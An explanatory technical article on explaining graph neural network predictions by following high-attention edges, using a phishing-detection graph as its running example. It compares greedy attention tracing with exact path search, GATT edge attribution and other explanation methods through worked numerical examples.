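# Explaining graph neural networks by following high-attention edges, compared with counterfactual and probabilistic explanations

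## What does a graph neural network compute, and what would explain one of its predictions?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be atoms in a molecule, papers that cite one another or people in a social network. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it, and the model combines these features with the pattern of edges to predict something about one node or the whole graph. It is hard to tell why the model made a particular prediction, because a node's result depends on its neighbours, their neighbours and many learned numbers. Researchers have proposed many ways to explain single predictions. Some graph neural networks have an attention mechanism, which gives every edge a weight, and one way to explain their predictions with little computation is to follow the edges with the largest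 weights.

For example, *EvoMail* (2025), a proposed spam and phishing detector, describes a graph whose nodes are emails, senders, receivers, domains, URLs and attachments. Its edges record relations, such as an email containing a URL or a domain hosting that URL. An email's features might encode its wording, and an attachment's might include a file hash. The task is to predict whether a given email is legitimate.

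This graph is heterogeneous, which Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) define in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* as having more than one type of node or more than one type of edge. A meta-path is a sequence of such types that defines one kind of connection. In *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2019) give the example of movie-actor-movie, which links two films that share an actor. Similarly, email-sender-email links two messages from one sender. The features of a film and those of an actor measure different things and may differ in length, so the model of Wang and colleagues learns a separate matrix for each node type that projects that type's features into a common space.

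*EvoMail* is not entirely clear about which graph it uses. Its problem statement describes the typed graph above, but its equations for constructing edges connect emails to other emails that share a sender or domain, arrive close together, or have similar wording. The difference matters a lot for explanation, because a path through this second graph can include only emails, while a path through the typed graph can also include a suspicious URL.

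### Message passing and attention

Most graph neural networks compute by message passing: layer by layer, each node updates its representation, a list of numbers that starts out as its features, from the representations of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the scheme a general form that covered at least eight earlier models. Write h(k, v) for the representation of node v after layer k. Layer k then computes

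m(k, v) = sum over the neighbours u of v of M( h(k−1, v), h(k−1, u), features of the edge )

h(k, v) = U( h(k−1, v), m(k, v) )

The function M produces a message for each neighbour, the layer sums these messages, and the function U combines the total with the node's previous representation. Training fits both functions. After the last layer, L, a classifier turns node v's final representation, h(L, v), into a prediction for that node. For a prediction about the whole graph, another function first pools the final representations of all the nodes.

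In the email graph, the first layer adds information about a URL to the email's representation, and information about the URL's domain to the URL's representation. After the second layer, the email's representation also depends on the domain. In a network with L layers, anything more than L steps from the email has no effect on the prediction.

How much should each neighbour count? Many popular architectures weigh all neighbours equally, for instance by taking their mean, as *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) points out. The graph attention network, or GAT, which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns the proportions from data. Its layer first multiplies each representation by a learned matrix W and computes an attention coefficient, a raw score, for each edge:

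c(k, u to v) = LeakyReLU( a · [ W h(k−1, v), W h(k−1, u) ] )

The square brackets join two lists end to end, a is a learned list of numbers, and LeakyReLU leaves positive values alone and shrinks negative ones. The coefficient can be any number. A softmax then turns the coefficients at one node into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

alpha(k, u to v) = exp( c(k, u to v) ) / sum over the neighbours w of v of exp( c(k, w to v) )

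The new representation is the weighted sum of the neighbours' transformed representations, followed by a nonlinear function σ:

h(k, v) = σ( sum over the neighbours u of v of alpha(k, u to v) × W h(k−1, u) )

In this example, an email has three neighbours: a URL, a sender and an earlier email it replies to. Each transformed representation is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Neighbour | Coefficient | Exponential (rounded) | Attention weight | Transformed representation | Weight × representation |
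|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Sender | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Earlier email | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 10, gives the weights, and the weighted sum is 1.4. A plain mean of the three numbers would be about 0.67.

An attention weight is a share, so a neighbour's weight can fall even when nothing about that neighbour changes. For example, if the URL's coefficient rises, the sender's weight drops. Wang and colleagues note that the weight from one node to another also generally differs from the weight in the reverse direction, partly because each softmax runs over a different set of neighbours. A layer often has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run in parallel with their own parameters. Each edge then has several weights at the same layer, and getting a single number requires choosing how to combine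 them.

Later designs compute the attention coefficient differently but keep the softmax and the weighted sum. *EvoMail* computes the coefficient from a language model's score for the pair of nodes, structural features such as the number of edges at each node, and the similarity of the nodes' current representations.

### The computation tree

The table left out the email's own previous representation. Veličković and colleagues count a node among its own neighbours, so this representation also contributes to the new one, through an edge from the node to itself called a self-loop. (*EvoMail* adds the previous representation through a separate matrix, outside the softmax.) The self-loop matters little with one layer, but with two it changes which edges contribute and how often.

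To see this, start at the target node and unroll the computation backwards. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, define the computation tree as follows. The target is the root, and below every node hang its neighbours and the node itself, one level for each layer. For the email in the example, whose URL has one further edge to a domain, the two levels look like this:

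| Feeds the email at layer 2 | What feeds that node at layer 1 |
|---|---|
| The email itself | The email, the URL, the sender, the earlier email |
| The URL | The URL, the email, the domain |
| The sender | The sender, the email |
| The earlier email | The earlier email, the email |

The graph has five nodes, but the tree has sixteen. The edge from the URL to the email appears in the tree twice. At layer 2, it carries the URL's representation directly to the root. At layer 1, it carries the URL's original features into the email's intermediate representation, which then reaches the root through the self-loop. The edge from the domain to the URL appears only once, because a message that reaches the URL at layer 2 arrives too late to be passed on to the email.

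Shin and colleagues report an example from a two-layer GAT trained on an artificial graph of spreading infections. One edge into the target node has an attention weight of 0.25 at the last layer and 0.9 at the first, but the first-layer message must then pass through a self-loop with a weight of 0.25. The edge's two occurrences therefore contribute 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, for a total of 0.475. This total is an edge attribution, a measure of how much an edge contributed to one prediction. Counting only the last-layer weight would miss almost half of it, and using the 0.9 without accounting for the self-loop would overstate it.

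### Explaining one prediction

The tree, or computation graph, contains all the information the network uses for its prediction at a node, so an explanation need not include anything outside it. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from this property. The whole tree would be perfectly accurate but useless as an explanation, because it soon grows too large to read when nodes have many edges, and it doesn't show which parts mattered.

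*Graph Learning* (2025) defines post-hoc explanation as explaining a model's predictions without modifying the model, and Jiang and colleagues say such an explanation should be compact and faithful to the model. Most explainers for graph neural networks are post-hoc and explain one prediction at a time, according to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026). The alternatives include methods that look for rules valid for any input, and networks designed to output an explanation with each prediction. Reading attention weights does not quite fit this scheme. It leaves the model unmodified, but it requires access to the model's internals, which *Graph Learning* assumes by default that an explainer does not have.

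Suppose a model has flagged an email as phishing. The explanation could be a path from a newly registered domain through a URL to the email. It could be a subgraph containing the email, its sender, the URL and the edges among them. It could be a list of edge scores, such as 0.7 for the URL's edge and 0.2 for the sender's. Or it could be an edit to the graph, such as deleting the edge to the URL, that stops the model from flagging the email.

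Some of these forms convert into one another. Keeping only the edges whose scores exceed a threshold turns the list into a subgraph. A path is already a subgraph, but a single chain of edges leading to the target cannot show some kinds of joint evidence. Ying and colleagues, for example, mention tasks in which an edge matters only if a second route closes a cycle with it.

### When is an explanation a good one?

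An analyst may well find the path from the new domain to the email convincing, which makes it plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility should be kept separate from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. If the model flagged the email because of its arrival time, the path is plausible but unfaithful, and an explanation that named the arrival time would be faithful even if it looked odd to the analyst.

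Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures how plausible an explanation is, rather than how faithful it is to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of the claim that some models, including attention models, are interpretable by design, and think it needs testing like any other. They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or input.

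A more recent definition is easier to test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Researchers can test this behaviour by changing the input and recording the output, and two such tests recur throughout the literature. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only the explanation is kept, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation is removed.

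An edge can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a triangle passed to a classifier that answers yes whenever a graph contains an edge. Any one edge of the triangle is sufficient for a yes, but it is not necessary, because two edges remain after its removal. If a filter flags an email only when the sender is unknown and the URL leads to a new domain, the URL's edge is necessary for the flag but not sufficient, because the sender must also be unknown. If an email carries several cues that are each sufficient, removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction, so a test of necessity assigns no importance to any single cue.

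Even "keeping only the explanation" can be tested in different ways. Azzolin and colleagues also consider a classifier that answers yes when every node has at least one edge. If only one edge of the triangle and its two endpoints remain, the answer is still yes, but adding back the third node without its edges changes the answer to no. So the edge passes if the test uses it alone, but it can fail if the test also includes graphs between the explanation and the full input, as the definition in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) does. A single edge is also the smallest subgraph that reproduces a yes under either rule, so someone who sees only that edge cannot tell which rule the classifier follows.

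Shanklin and colleagues prove that a standard measure of sufficiency and a standard measure of the effect of removal can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Both kinds of probe also run the model on altered graphs. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns that such graphs may fall outside the range of the training data, which can make the measures ineffective. An email with its sender removed, for example, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may reveal little about how the model handled the original email.

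*EvoMail* contrasts its evidence paths with counterfactual and probabilistic explanations, and with decomposition methods, which pass relevance scores backwards through the network. Its attention tracing starts at the flagged email and follows the highest attention weights backwards through the graph, without checking whether the resulting path is sufficient or necessary. A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to the graph that flips the prediction, so necessity is part of its search criterion. A probabilistic method assigns probabilities to many candidate subgraphs, so it allows for several subgraphs that explain the prediction about equally well.

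## How is an evidence path extracted by following attention?

*EvoMail*, a preprint from September 2025, extracts its evidence path after the detector has scored an email. Tracing looks up the attention weights that the network has already computed for every edge it used at every layer. It starts at the email and moves to the neighbour with the largest weight at the last layer, L. From there, it moves to the neighbour with the largest weight at layer L−1, and continues one layer lower at each step. This tracing is greedy because it follows the highest-attention edge at each node and never revisits an earlier choice.

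### The algorithm

*EvoMail* limits each node v to messages from at most K selected neighbours. It defines the confidence at v in layer k as the largest attention weight among them:

confidence(v, k) = max over the selected neighbours u of v of alpha(k, u to v)

Write p(0) for the target email and p(i) for the node that the trace reaches after i steps. Step i then picks

p(i) = the selected neighbour u of p(i−1) with the largest alpha(L−i+1, u to p(i−1))

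The layer number falls by one at each step because the trace moves down the computation tree, which has one level per layer.

Tracing ends after a maximum number of steps, D_max, or when the confidence at the current node is below a threshold, alpha_min:

```
path = [target]
v = target
steps = 0
for k = L, L-1, ..., 1:
    if steps = D_max: stop
    u = selected neighbour of v with the largest alpha(k, u to v)
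    if alpha(k, u to v) < alpha_min: stop
    add u to path
    v = u
    steps = steps + 1
return path
```

A path can have at most L edges, since there are no attention weights below layer 1.

The procedure takes little computation. Finding the largest of K neighbours' weights takes K−1 comparisons, and checking it against the threshold takes one more, so a full trace through L layers needs at most L × K comparisons, or 96 for three layers and 32 neighbours. If the program kept the weights from the original run, the trace doesn't need to run the model again. A method that tests edges by deleting them must run the model again for each deletion it tries.

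*EvoMail* also uses the paths in training. It generates adversarial emails to test its detector, and for each phishing email the detector misses, it stores the representations, attention weights and traced path. It groups similar failures, partly by comparing these records, and keeps one representative of each group for later training.

*EvoMail* selects K neighbours before it computes any attention, which limits what a path can show. The selection score combines the neighbours' position in the graph, how often they occur together with the node, and how similar their initial representations are. If a sender has 200 earlier emails and K is 8, the path can pass through only eight of them, and it doesn't show why the model dropped the other 192.

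The classifier also uses the email's concatenated representations from all L layers. A message that reaches the email at layer 1 therefore has a direct route to the classifier, but a trace that starts at layer L never follows it. The rule also allows a path to return to an email it has already visited. The relations that *EvoMail* uses to connect emails, such as a shared sender or similar wording, hold in both directions, so the strongest neighbour of the second email could well be the first.

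*EvoMail*'s tracing rule uses one attention weight per edge, although its complexity analysis allows for several attention heads. Averaging the heads' weights, taking the largest weight, or tracing each head separately can give different paths.

### A phishing email traced step by step

Suppose a two-layer network scores an email, E, whose neighbours are its sender, S, and a domain, D. The sender is connected to three earlier emails, M1, M2 and M3. The domain is connected to a URL, U, and to a host, H, the server behind the domain. Each node's representation is a single number, which is higher for more suspicious nodes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example omits self-loops, learned matrices and nonlinear functions, so each update is an attention-weighted sum. The starting values are M1 = −1, M2 = 2, M3 = 2, U = 1 and H = 10.

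| Layer | Node | Attention-weighted sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0.4 × M1 + 0.3 × M2 + 0.3 × M3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | D | 0.9 × U + 0.1 × H | 1.9 |
| 2 | E | 0.55 × S + 0.45 × D | 1.295 |

The result for E is its score, and a score above 0.9 means phishing, so the network flags the email.

Greedy tracing starts at E in layer 2. The sender, S, has a weight of 0.55 and the domain has 0.45, so the trace moves to S. At layer 1, M1 has a weight of 0.4 and the other two nodes feeding into S have 0.3 each, so the trace moves to M1. No layers remain, so the evidence path is E, S, M1. An analyst would read it as a claim that the email looks like phishing because of its sender, and in particular one earlier email from that sender.

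This result assumes a threshold of 0.4 or lower. With a threshold of 0.5, the trace reaches S through the edge with weight 0.55 but stops there, because the largest weight into S is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, it returns E alone. The network's computation is the same in all three cases, so the length of the path depends partly on a setting that doesn't affect the prediction.

The trace never examined the weights into D, because it had already left E through the sender. It didn't use the node values either. If M1 were 5 instead of −1 and the weights stayed the same, the score would rise from 1.295 to 2.615, but the path would still be E, S, M1. (In a real network the weights depend on the representations, so such a change could alter the path as well.)

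### What does the "confidence" measure?

The confidence is the largest weight that a softmax assigned to any neighbour. Despite its name, it is not the probability that the prediction or the path is right, and *EvoMail* does not calibrate it against cases in which a path turned out to be correct. For example, if an email has only one neighbour, the softmax gives that neighbour a weight of 1, so the confidence is 1 whatever the neighbour is and whether or not the classifier is right about the email.

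The lowest possible value also depends on the number of neighbours. Since K weights sum to 1, the largest can't be smaller than 1/K, which it equals when all neighbours have the same weight. *EvoMail* considers four values of K:

| K | Lowest possible confidence | A threshold of 0.1 as a multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 0.042 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 3.2 |

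A threshold of 0.1 never stops the trace at a node with eight neighbours, because even uniform attention gives each neighbour 0.125, but with 32 neighbours it stops the trace unless one of them has more than three times an equal share.

The problem remains when K is fixed, because some nodes have fewer than K neighbours. In the phishing example, E has two, so its confidence can't fall below 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 can never stop the trace there. The same threshold can stop the trace at S, which has three neighbours. It accepts the step from E to S, with a weight of 0.55, and rejects the step from S to M1, with a weight of 0.4. Yet the step to M1 stands out more relative to an equal share, because 0.4 is 1.2 times one third, while 0.55 is 1.1 times one half. Dividing each weight by an equal share would make the threshold more consistent across nodes, although the result still wouldn't be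 a probability of being right.

The temperature, a number by which *EvoMail* divides the attention coefficients before the softmax, also affects the confidence. For example, if three neighbours have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes the weights to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and doubling it changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The first neighbour has the largest weight each time, but the confidence ranges from 0.47 to 0.78 for the same three coefficients.

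The weights also leave out the email's own content, which *EvoMail* adds outside the softmax. The neighbours' weights therefore sum to 1 whether their messages dominate the update or barely affect it. Even if an email's wording is enough for the classifier to flag it, the tracing rule will still move to a neighbour, possibly with high confidence, unless the threshold stops it at the start.

Even with the correct definition, the numbers on a path are easy to misread. *EvoMail* pairs each node with the confidence of the next step, so S would be paired with 0.4, the weight of the edge from M1, rather than the 0.55 that led the trace to S. M1 is at the end of a full-length path and has no next step, so the formula would need a weight from a layer that doesn't exist. *EvoMail* also uses "confidence" for what seems to be a different quantity, the detector's score for an email, which rises from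 0.78 to 0.92 in a case study of a disguised phishing email.

### From the path to a written explanation

A path consists of nodes, but an analyst may also want to know what was suspicious about each one. *EvoMail* therefore scores the features of every node on the path by multiplying a gradient by an input:

importance(feature i of node v) = | ∂f(v) / ∂x(i, v) | × | x(i, v) |

Here x(i, v) is the value of the feature and f(v) is the detector's output for node v. The derivative measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. If an email contains three URLs and the derivative for the URL count is 0.1, the importance of that feature is 0.3. The program then reports the features with the highest importance.

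Both factors are absolute values, so the result doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. In the phishing example, the derivative of E's score with respect to M1 is 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. M1 has a value of −1, so its importance is 0.22, the same as it would be with a value of +1. But M1 lowers the score by 0.22, so listing it as an important feature of a phishing email would mislead the analyst.

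A more basic problem is that the formula differentiates the output for node v with respect to v's own features. If v is an earlier email on the path, the result measures what would change the detector's classification of that earlier email, not of the email being explained. The calculation above avoided this by differentiating E's score with respect to M1, as an explanation of E requires. If *EvoMail* follows its formula literally, the features it reports for the rest of the path explain other predictions.

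This step also takes more computation than the tracing. Computing gradients requires a backward pass through the network, and the formula as written requires one for each node's output. A single backward pass from the target's score would give the derivatives for all nodes.

The last step fills in a text template with the detector's score, a summary of the path, and a description of the top features of the nodes on it. The summary uses each node's type and confidence, among other information. For the phishing example, the result might be "Flagged as phishing, score 1.295. Main evidence: the sender, then an earlier email from this sender." The text would read smoothly even if the path had little to do with the score, because the template only rewords what the previous steps produced.

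*EvoMail* illustrates its explanations with a graph in which high-attention edges highlight two suspicious domains, two disguised URLs and a link between a forged attachment and a sender. But the tracing rule returns only a single chain, so a graph with several branches would need several traces or a different way of selecting edges.

### Earlier ways of tracing attention

Researchers were extracting paths from attention weights in graphs well before *EvoMail*, though they selected the paths in different ways. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) did this for product recommendation in *KGAT*. Their network predicts whether a user will adopt an item, using a graph that connects users to items, such as books, and items to facts about them, such as their authors. They used attention scores to extract paths between one randomly selected Amazon user and the novel *The Last Colony*. The path with the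 highest score led from the user to *Old Man's War*, then to its author, John Scalzi, and from him to *The Last Colony*. They turned this path into a sentence that recommends *The Last Colony* because the user had "watched" *Old Man's War*.

Here both ends of the path are known in advance, whereas in *EvoMail* only the start is known. KGAT also computes one weight per edge and reuses it at every layer, so steps don't need to be matched to layers. But Wang and colleagues do not specify how they combined the edge weights into a score for the whole path, and the choice can change which path scores highest. Suppose one path has weights of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.5 and 0.35. Multiplying the weights favors the first path, 0.18 to 0.175, but taking the minimum favors the second, 0.35 to 0.2.

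Wang and colleagues point out that one of the extracted paths passes through the fact that a book's original language is English, which is too general to explain much. They also trained a one-layer version of the model that weighs all neighbours equally. Its recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations, was 0.1377 on the Amazon data, compared with 0.1393 with attention. The gap was larger on data from the review site Yelp, at 0.0657 against 0.0693. The small gap on the Amazon data, which supplied the example, is a reason not to treat the attention weights as the main source of the model's accuracy, though it doesn't show that they had no effect on its recommendations.

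In *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave attention scores to whole paths instead of single edges. Their model answers multiple-choice questions using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. For example, a path supporting the answer "schoolroom" might connect "child" to "classroom" and "classroom" to "schoolroom". The method first picks the answer entity and the path length with the highest scores. It then finds the best path of that length by dynamic programming, which extends the best shorter paths instead of listing every possible path.

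This last search is exact, so it always finds the highest-scoring path, which a greedy search might miss. However, the score is fairly coarse. It depends on the question and answer option, the relations along the path and the types of the nodes at its ends, but not on which entities lie in between. Two paths with the same relations and end types therefore tie, even if only one makes sense.

Of these methods, *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to *EvoMail*, as it also follows weights from node to node. Its graph contains a special node for the question and one answer option, with edges to the entities they mention. To interpret an answer, *QA-GNN* starts at this node and runs a best-first search, which keeps a list of edges it could follow next and always follows the most promising one. Unlike greedy tracing, this search can return to a branch it passed over earlier.

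In one example, the search led from the question node to both "elevator" and "basement", from each of these to "building", and from there to "office building", the model's answer. Yasunaga and colleagues stress that the result is a subgraph, whereas earlier models listed individual paths. *EvoMail*'s rule would have followed only one of "elevator" and "basement", although together they point to an office building much more clearly than either does alone.

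The weights in QA-GNN also have a different meaning. In *EvoMail*, the weights of the messages arriving at a node sum to 1, but according to the equations in *QA-GNN*, the weights of the messages leaving a node sum to 1. A high weight from the question node to "elevator" thus means that "elevator" gets a large share of the question node's outgoing attention, not that it contributed much to the question node. A search outwards from the question node follows messages forwards, while *EvoMail* traces them backwards.

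QA-GNN has five layers, and its description of the search does not specify which layer's weights to follow. The choice matters because attention can differ between layers. In another example, Yasunaga and colleagues asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. In the first layer, the question node spread its attention over "hair" and "round brush", but in the last layer it attended strongly to "round brush" and only weakly to "hair". *EvoMail* avoids this ambiguity by assigning one layer to each step.

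*EvoMail* compares its tracing to GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues describe as a way to identify important pathways in a graph. But GNNExplainer does not use attention weights to find them. According to *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it learns a small mask that preserves the prediction. It therefore has to run the model repeatedly on masked versions of the graph.

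*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019) combined a learned mask with step-by-step tracing to explain a network trained to imitate breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores a graph outwards from a starting node. For each node the search had reached, an explainer learned a mask over the surrounding edges and took the edge with the largest value as the link to the node's predecessor. Repeating this back to the starting node gave a path. Because the true algorithm is known, every step had a correct answer. The explainer picked the right predecessor in 93.85% of cases, and 82.16% of the paths contained no error.

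Small errors add up quickly along a path. If three independent steps are each right 93.85% of the time, all three will be right only about 83% of the time. The procedure was also easier than greedy tracing, because after each step it continued from the true predecessor, even if the explainer had picked another node. *EvoMail*'s rule has no such correction, so a wrong choice at the first step determines which edges it can consider at the second.

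## Does following one edge at a time find the most important path?

In the phishing example, greedy tracing went from the email, E, to its sender, S, and then to an earlier email, M1, along edges with attention weights of 0.55 and 0.4. The product of these weights, 0.22, is the path weight. It means that M1's starting value has a share of 0.22 in the email's final number. But the path from E through the domain, D, to the URL, U, has a weight of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, almost twice as much. So even if a path's importance is simply its weight, greedy tracing missed the most important path. (Whether weight is a good measure of importance is a separate problem, because it ignores the sign and size of the messages.)

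### How far can the greedy path fall short?

The example has only five full-length paths:

| Path | Attention weights | Path weight |
|---|---|---|
| E, D, U | 0.45 × 0.9 | 0.405 |
| E, S, M1 | 0.55 × 0.4 | 0.22 |
| E, S, M2 | 0.55 × 0.3 | 0.165 |
| E, S, M3 | 0.55 × 0.3 | 0.165 |
| E, D, H | 0.45 × 0.1 | 0.045 |

The attention weights at each node sum to 1, so the path weights do too. The three paths through the sender sum to 0.55 and the two through the domain sum to 0.45, which are the weights of the edges into E. The first greedy step therefore picks the neighbour whose paths have the largest total weight. That neighbour is the sender, but its 0.55 is split among three earlier emails, none of which contributes much. Almost all of the domain's 0.45 comes from one URL. Greedy tracing picks the neighbour with the largest total and then the best single path through it, which may not be the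 best path overall.

If every node has K neighbours and the network has L layers, the best path can outweigh the greedy path by a factor of at most K^(L−1), which is 64 for three layers and eight neighbours. The greedy path starts with the largest available weight, so no other path can start with a larger one. At each later step, the largest of the K weights is at least 1/K, so the greedy path's total weight shrinks by at most a factor of K, while another path's might not shrink at all. The gap gets close to the bound only if the target and the greedy branch spread their attention almost evenly while another branch concentrates it on one node at every step. Smaller gaps, like the one in the phishing example, can occur without this pattern.

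In a two-layer network, the greedy path is certain to be the best one if its weight exceeds the second-largest edge weight at the target, because a path through any other neighbour weighs at most as much as that neighbour's own edge. In the example, the greedy path weighs 0.22 and the second-largest edge weight is 0.45, so the path fails this check. If the sender had a weight of 0.8 and the domain 0.2, the greedy path would weigh 0.32 and no other path could weigh more. Deeper networks need a similar check at every step.

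### Finding the best path exactly

Dynamic programming, which Feng and colleagues used to find the best path in ConceptNet, can also find the path with the largest weight here. Write B(k, v) for the largest weight of any path that runs through layers 1 to k and ends at node v. Then

B(0, v) = 1

B(k, v) = max over the neighbours u of v of alpha(k, u to v) × B(k−1, u)

The program works upwards from layer 1 and records which neighbour gave each maximum. In the example, B(1, S) is 0.4, from neighbour M1, and B(1, D) is 0.9, from neighbour U. At layer 2, the program compares 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 with 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and picks D. Reading the records back from E gives the path E, D, U.

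This works because attention weights are never negative. The path from U into D outweighs the path from H into D, and multiplying both by 0.45 doesn't change their order, so the program can discard the lighter path as soon as it has compared the two.

The exact search processes each edge at most once per layer. In a graph of 1,000 emails with ten neighbours each, a ten-layer network has ten billion paths into every email, but the search needs at most 100,000 multiplications. The saving matters less in a shallow network. With three layers and 32 neighbours, there are only 32,768 paths, and a program could try them all. Greedy tracing is still faster, at 96 comparisons or fewer. But the network has already passed a list of numbers along every one of these edges to make its prediction, so the exact search adds little to the total computation, and speed is a weak reason to prefer the greedy path.

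A single path may not be enough, and the same approach can also find the next-best paths. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) do this by grouping the remaining paths by where they first depart from the best one. In the email example, these paths either avoid D or go through D but avoid U. The best path in the first group is E, S, M1 (0.22), and the best in the second is E, D, H (0.045), so E, S, M1 comes second overall. Splitting its group again gives the third-best path, and so on. The number of paths doesn't have to be decided in advance.

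Path weights are comparable only between paths of the same length. Every extra edge multiplies the weight by a number no greater than 1, so the one-edge path from E to S, at 0.55, has a larger weight than every two-edge path in the table. *EvoMail* can stop a trace early, and a search for the largest product would always stop as early as possible. Self-loops partly solve this problem in networks that have them. A message that reaches the email directly at layer 1 then stays there through a self-loop at layer 2, so its path has full length and its weight includes the self-loop's weight.

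### Adding up all the paths

The best path in the example has a weight of 0.405, so the other four paths account for most of the total. In a larger network, the best path may account for very little. If the strongest neighbour has a weight of 0.3 at every node, the best path through three layers has a weight of 0.027, and an analyst who sees only this path misses the paths that make up the other 97.3% of the total.

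Several weak paths to the same node can also outweigh the strongest single path when added together. Suppose an email has four neighbours, all emails, with a weight of 0.25 each. Three of them contain the same URL, which has a weight of 0.4 at each. The fourth has an attachment with a weight of 0.9. The path to the attachment weighs 0.225 and each path to the URL only 0.1, so a search for the best path returns the attachment. But the three paths to the URL add up to 0.3. An analyst would probably want to know that the URL appears in three related emails, which no single path would show.

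GATT, the method of Shin and colleagues, adds up paths for each edge. It finds every occurrence of the edge in the computation tree, multiplies the attention weight there by all the weights between that occurrence and the root, and sums the results:

GATT(u to w) = sum over the occurrences of the edge of ( its attention weight × the product of the weights from w up to the target )

Building the tree would be wasteful, since the same nodes recur many times. Matrix multiplication gives the same result. Let A(k) be a table whose entry in row w and column u is alpha(k, u to w), with 0 where there is no edge. Multiplying two such tables, A(L) × A(L−1), gives a table whose entry in row v and column w is

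sum over the nodes x of alpha(L, x to v) × alpha(L−1, w to x)

This is the total weight of all two-step paths from w to v through the last two layers. Multiplying by A(L−2) extends the paths by another step. So let C(j) be the product of the last j tables, where C(0) has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because a path of no steps can only end where it began. An occurrence of the edge at layer m has L−m layers above it, and therefore

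GATT(u to w) = sum for m = 1 to L of C(L−m)[v, w] × alpha(m, u to w)

where v is the target. In the infection example from the first section, w and v are the same node, so the formula gives C(0)[v, v] × 0.25 + C(1)[v, v] × 0.9 = 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, as before.

Once a program has stored the products C, scoring each edge takes about L multiplications. The method has no settings to tune and nothing to train, so the same network always yields the same scores.

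According to Shin and colleagues, earlier studies that used attention as an explanation mostly averaged an edge's weights over the layers. For the infection edge, this gives (0.25 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.575. More seriously, an average doesn't account for where an edge is. The table below compares the two measures for the phishing example, assuming each edge has the same weight at both layers.

| Edge | Average over layers | GATT |
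|---|---|---|
| U to D | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| S to E | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| D to E | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| M1 to S | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| M2 to S | 0.3 | 0.165 |
| M3 to S | 0.3 | 0.165 |
| H to D | 0.1 | 0.045 |

Averaging ranks the edge from U to D first, although only 0.45 of what D receives goes on to E. It also counts that edge's weight at layer 2, when the message arrives at D too late to affect E.

Unlike averaging, GATT multiplies each weight by the later ones and adds up the results without dividing by the number of occurrences. Shin and colleagues also tried each change alone. Adding up the weights without multiplying by the later ones would give the infection edge 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15, which is more than the target's total attention at a layer. Multiplying by the later weights but dividing by the number of occurrences would give 0.475 / 2 = 0.2375, which penalises an edge for contributing by two routes.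 Full GATT did better than either in their experiments.

The scores still don't identify a path. A greedy trace over the GATT column would again start with the edge from S, at 0.55, and continue to M1. This isn't a flaw in GATT, which measures the total for each edge, but it means that better edge scores don't fix a greedy search. Explaining with paths requires a search over whole paths, and printing each path's weight next to it would help. In the example, the best two paths together account for 0.625 of the total.

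### Walks scored by relevance

The approaches so far multiply attention weights, but a path search can use other numbers, and most research on finding important paths in graph neural networks does not rely on attention. Much of it concerns walks, which are like paths but can visit a node more than once.

Xiong and colleagues score walks by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the nodes that fed the last layer, in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each node's portion among the nodes that fed it, and so on back to the input. The proportions depend on the edges, the nodes' representations, and the learned matrices. A walk's relevance is the portion of the output passed back along the entire walk.

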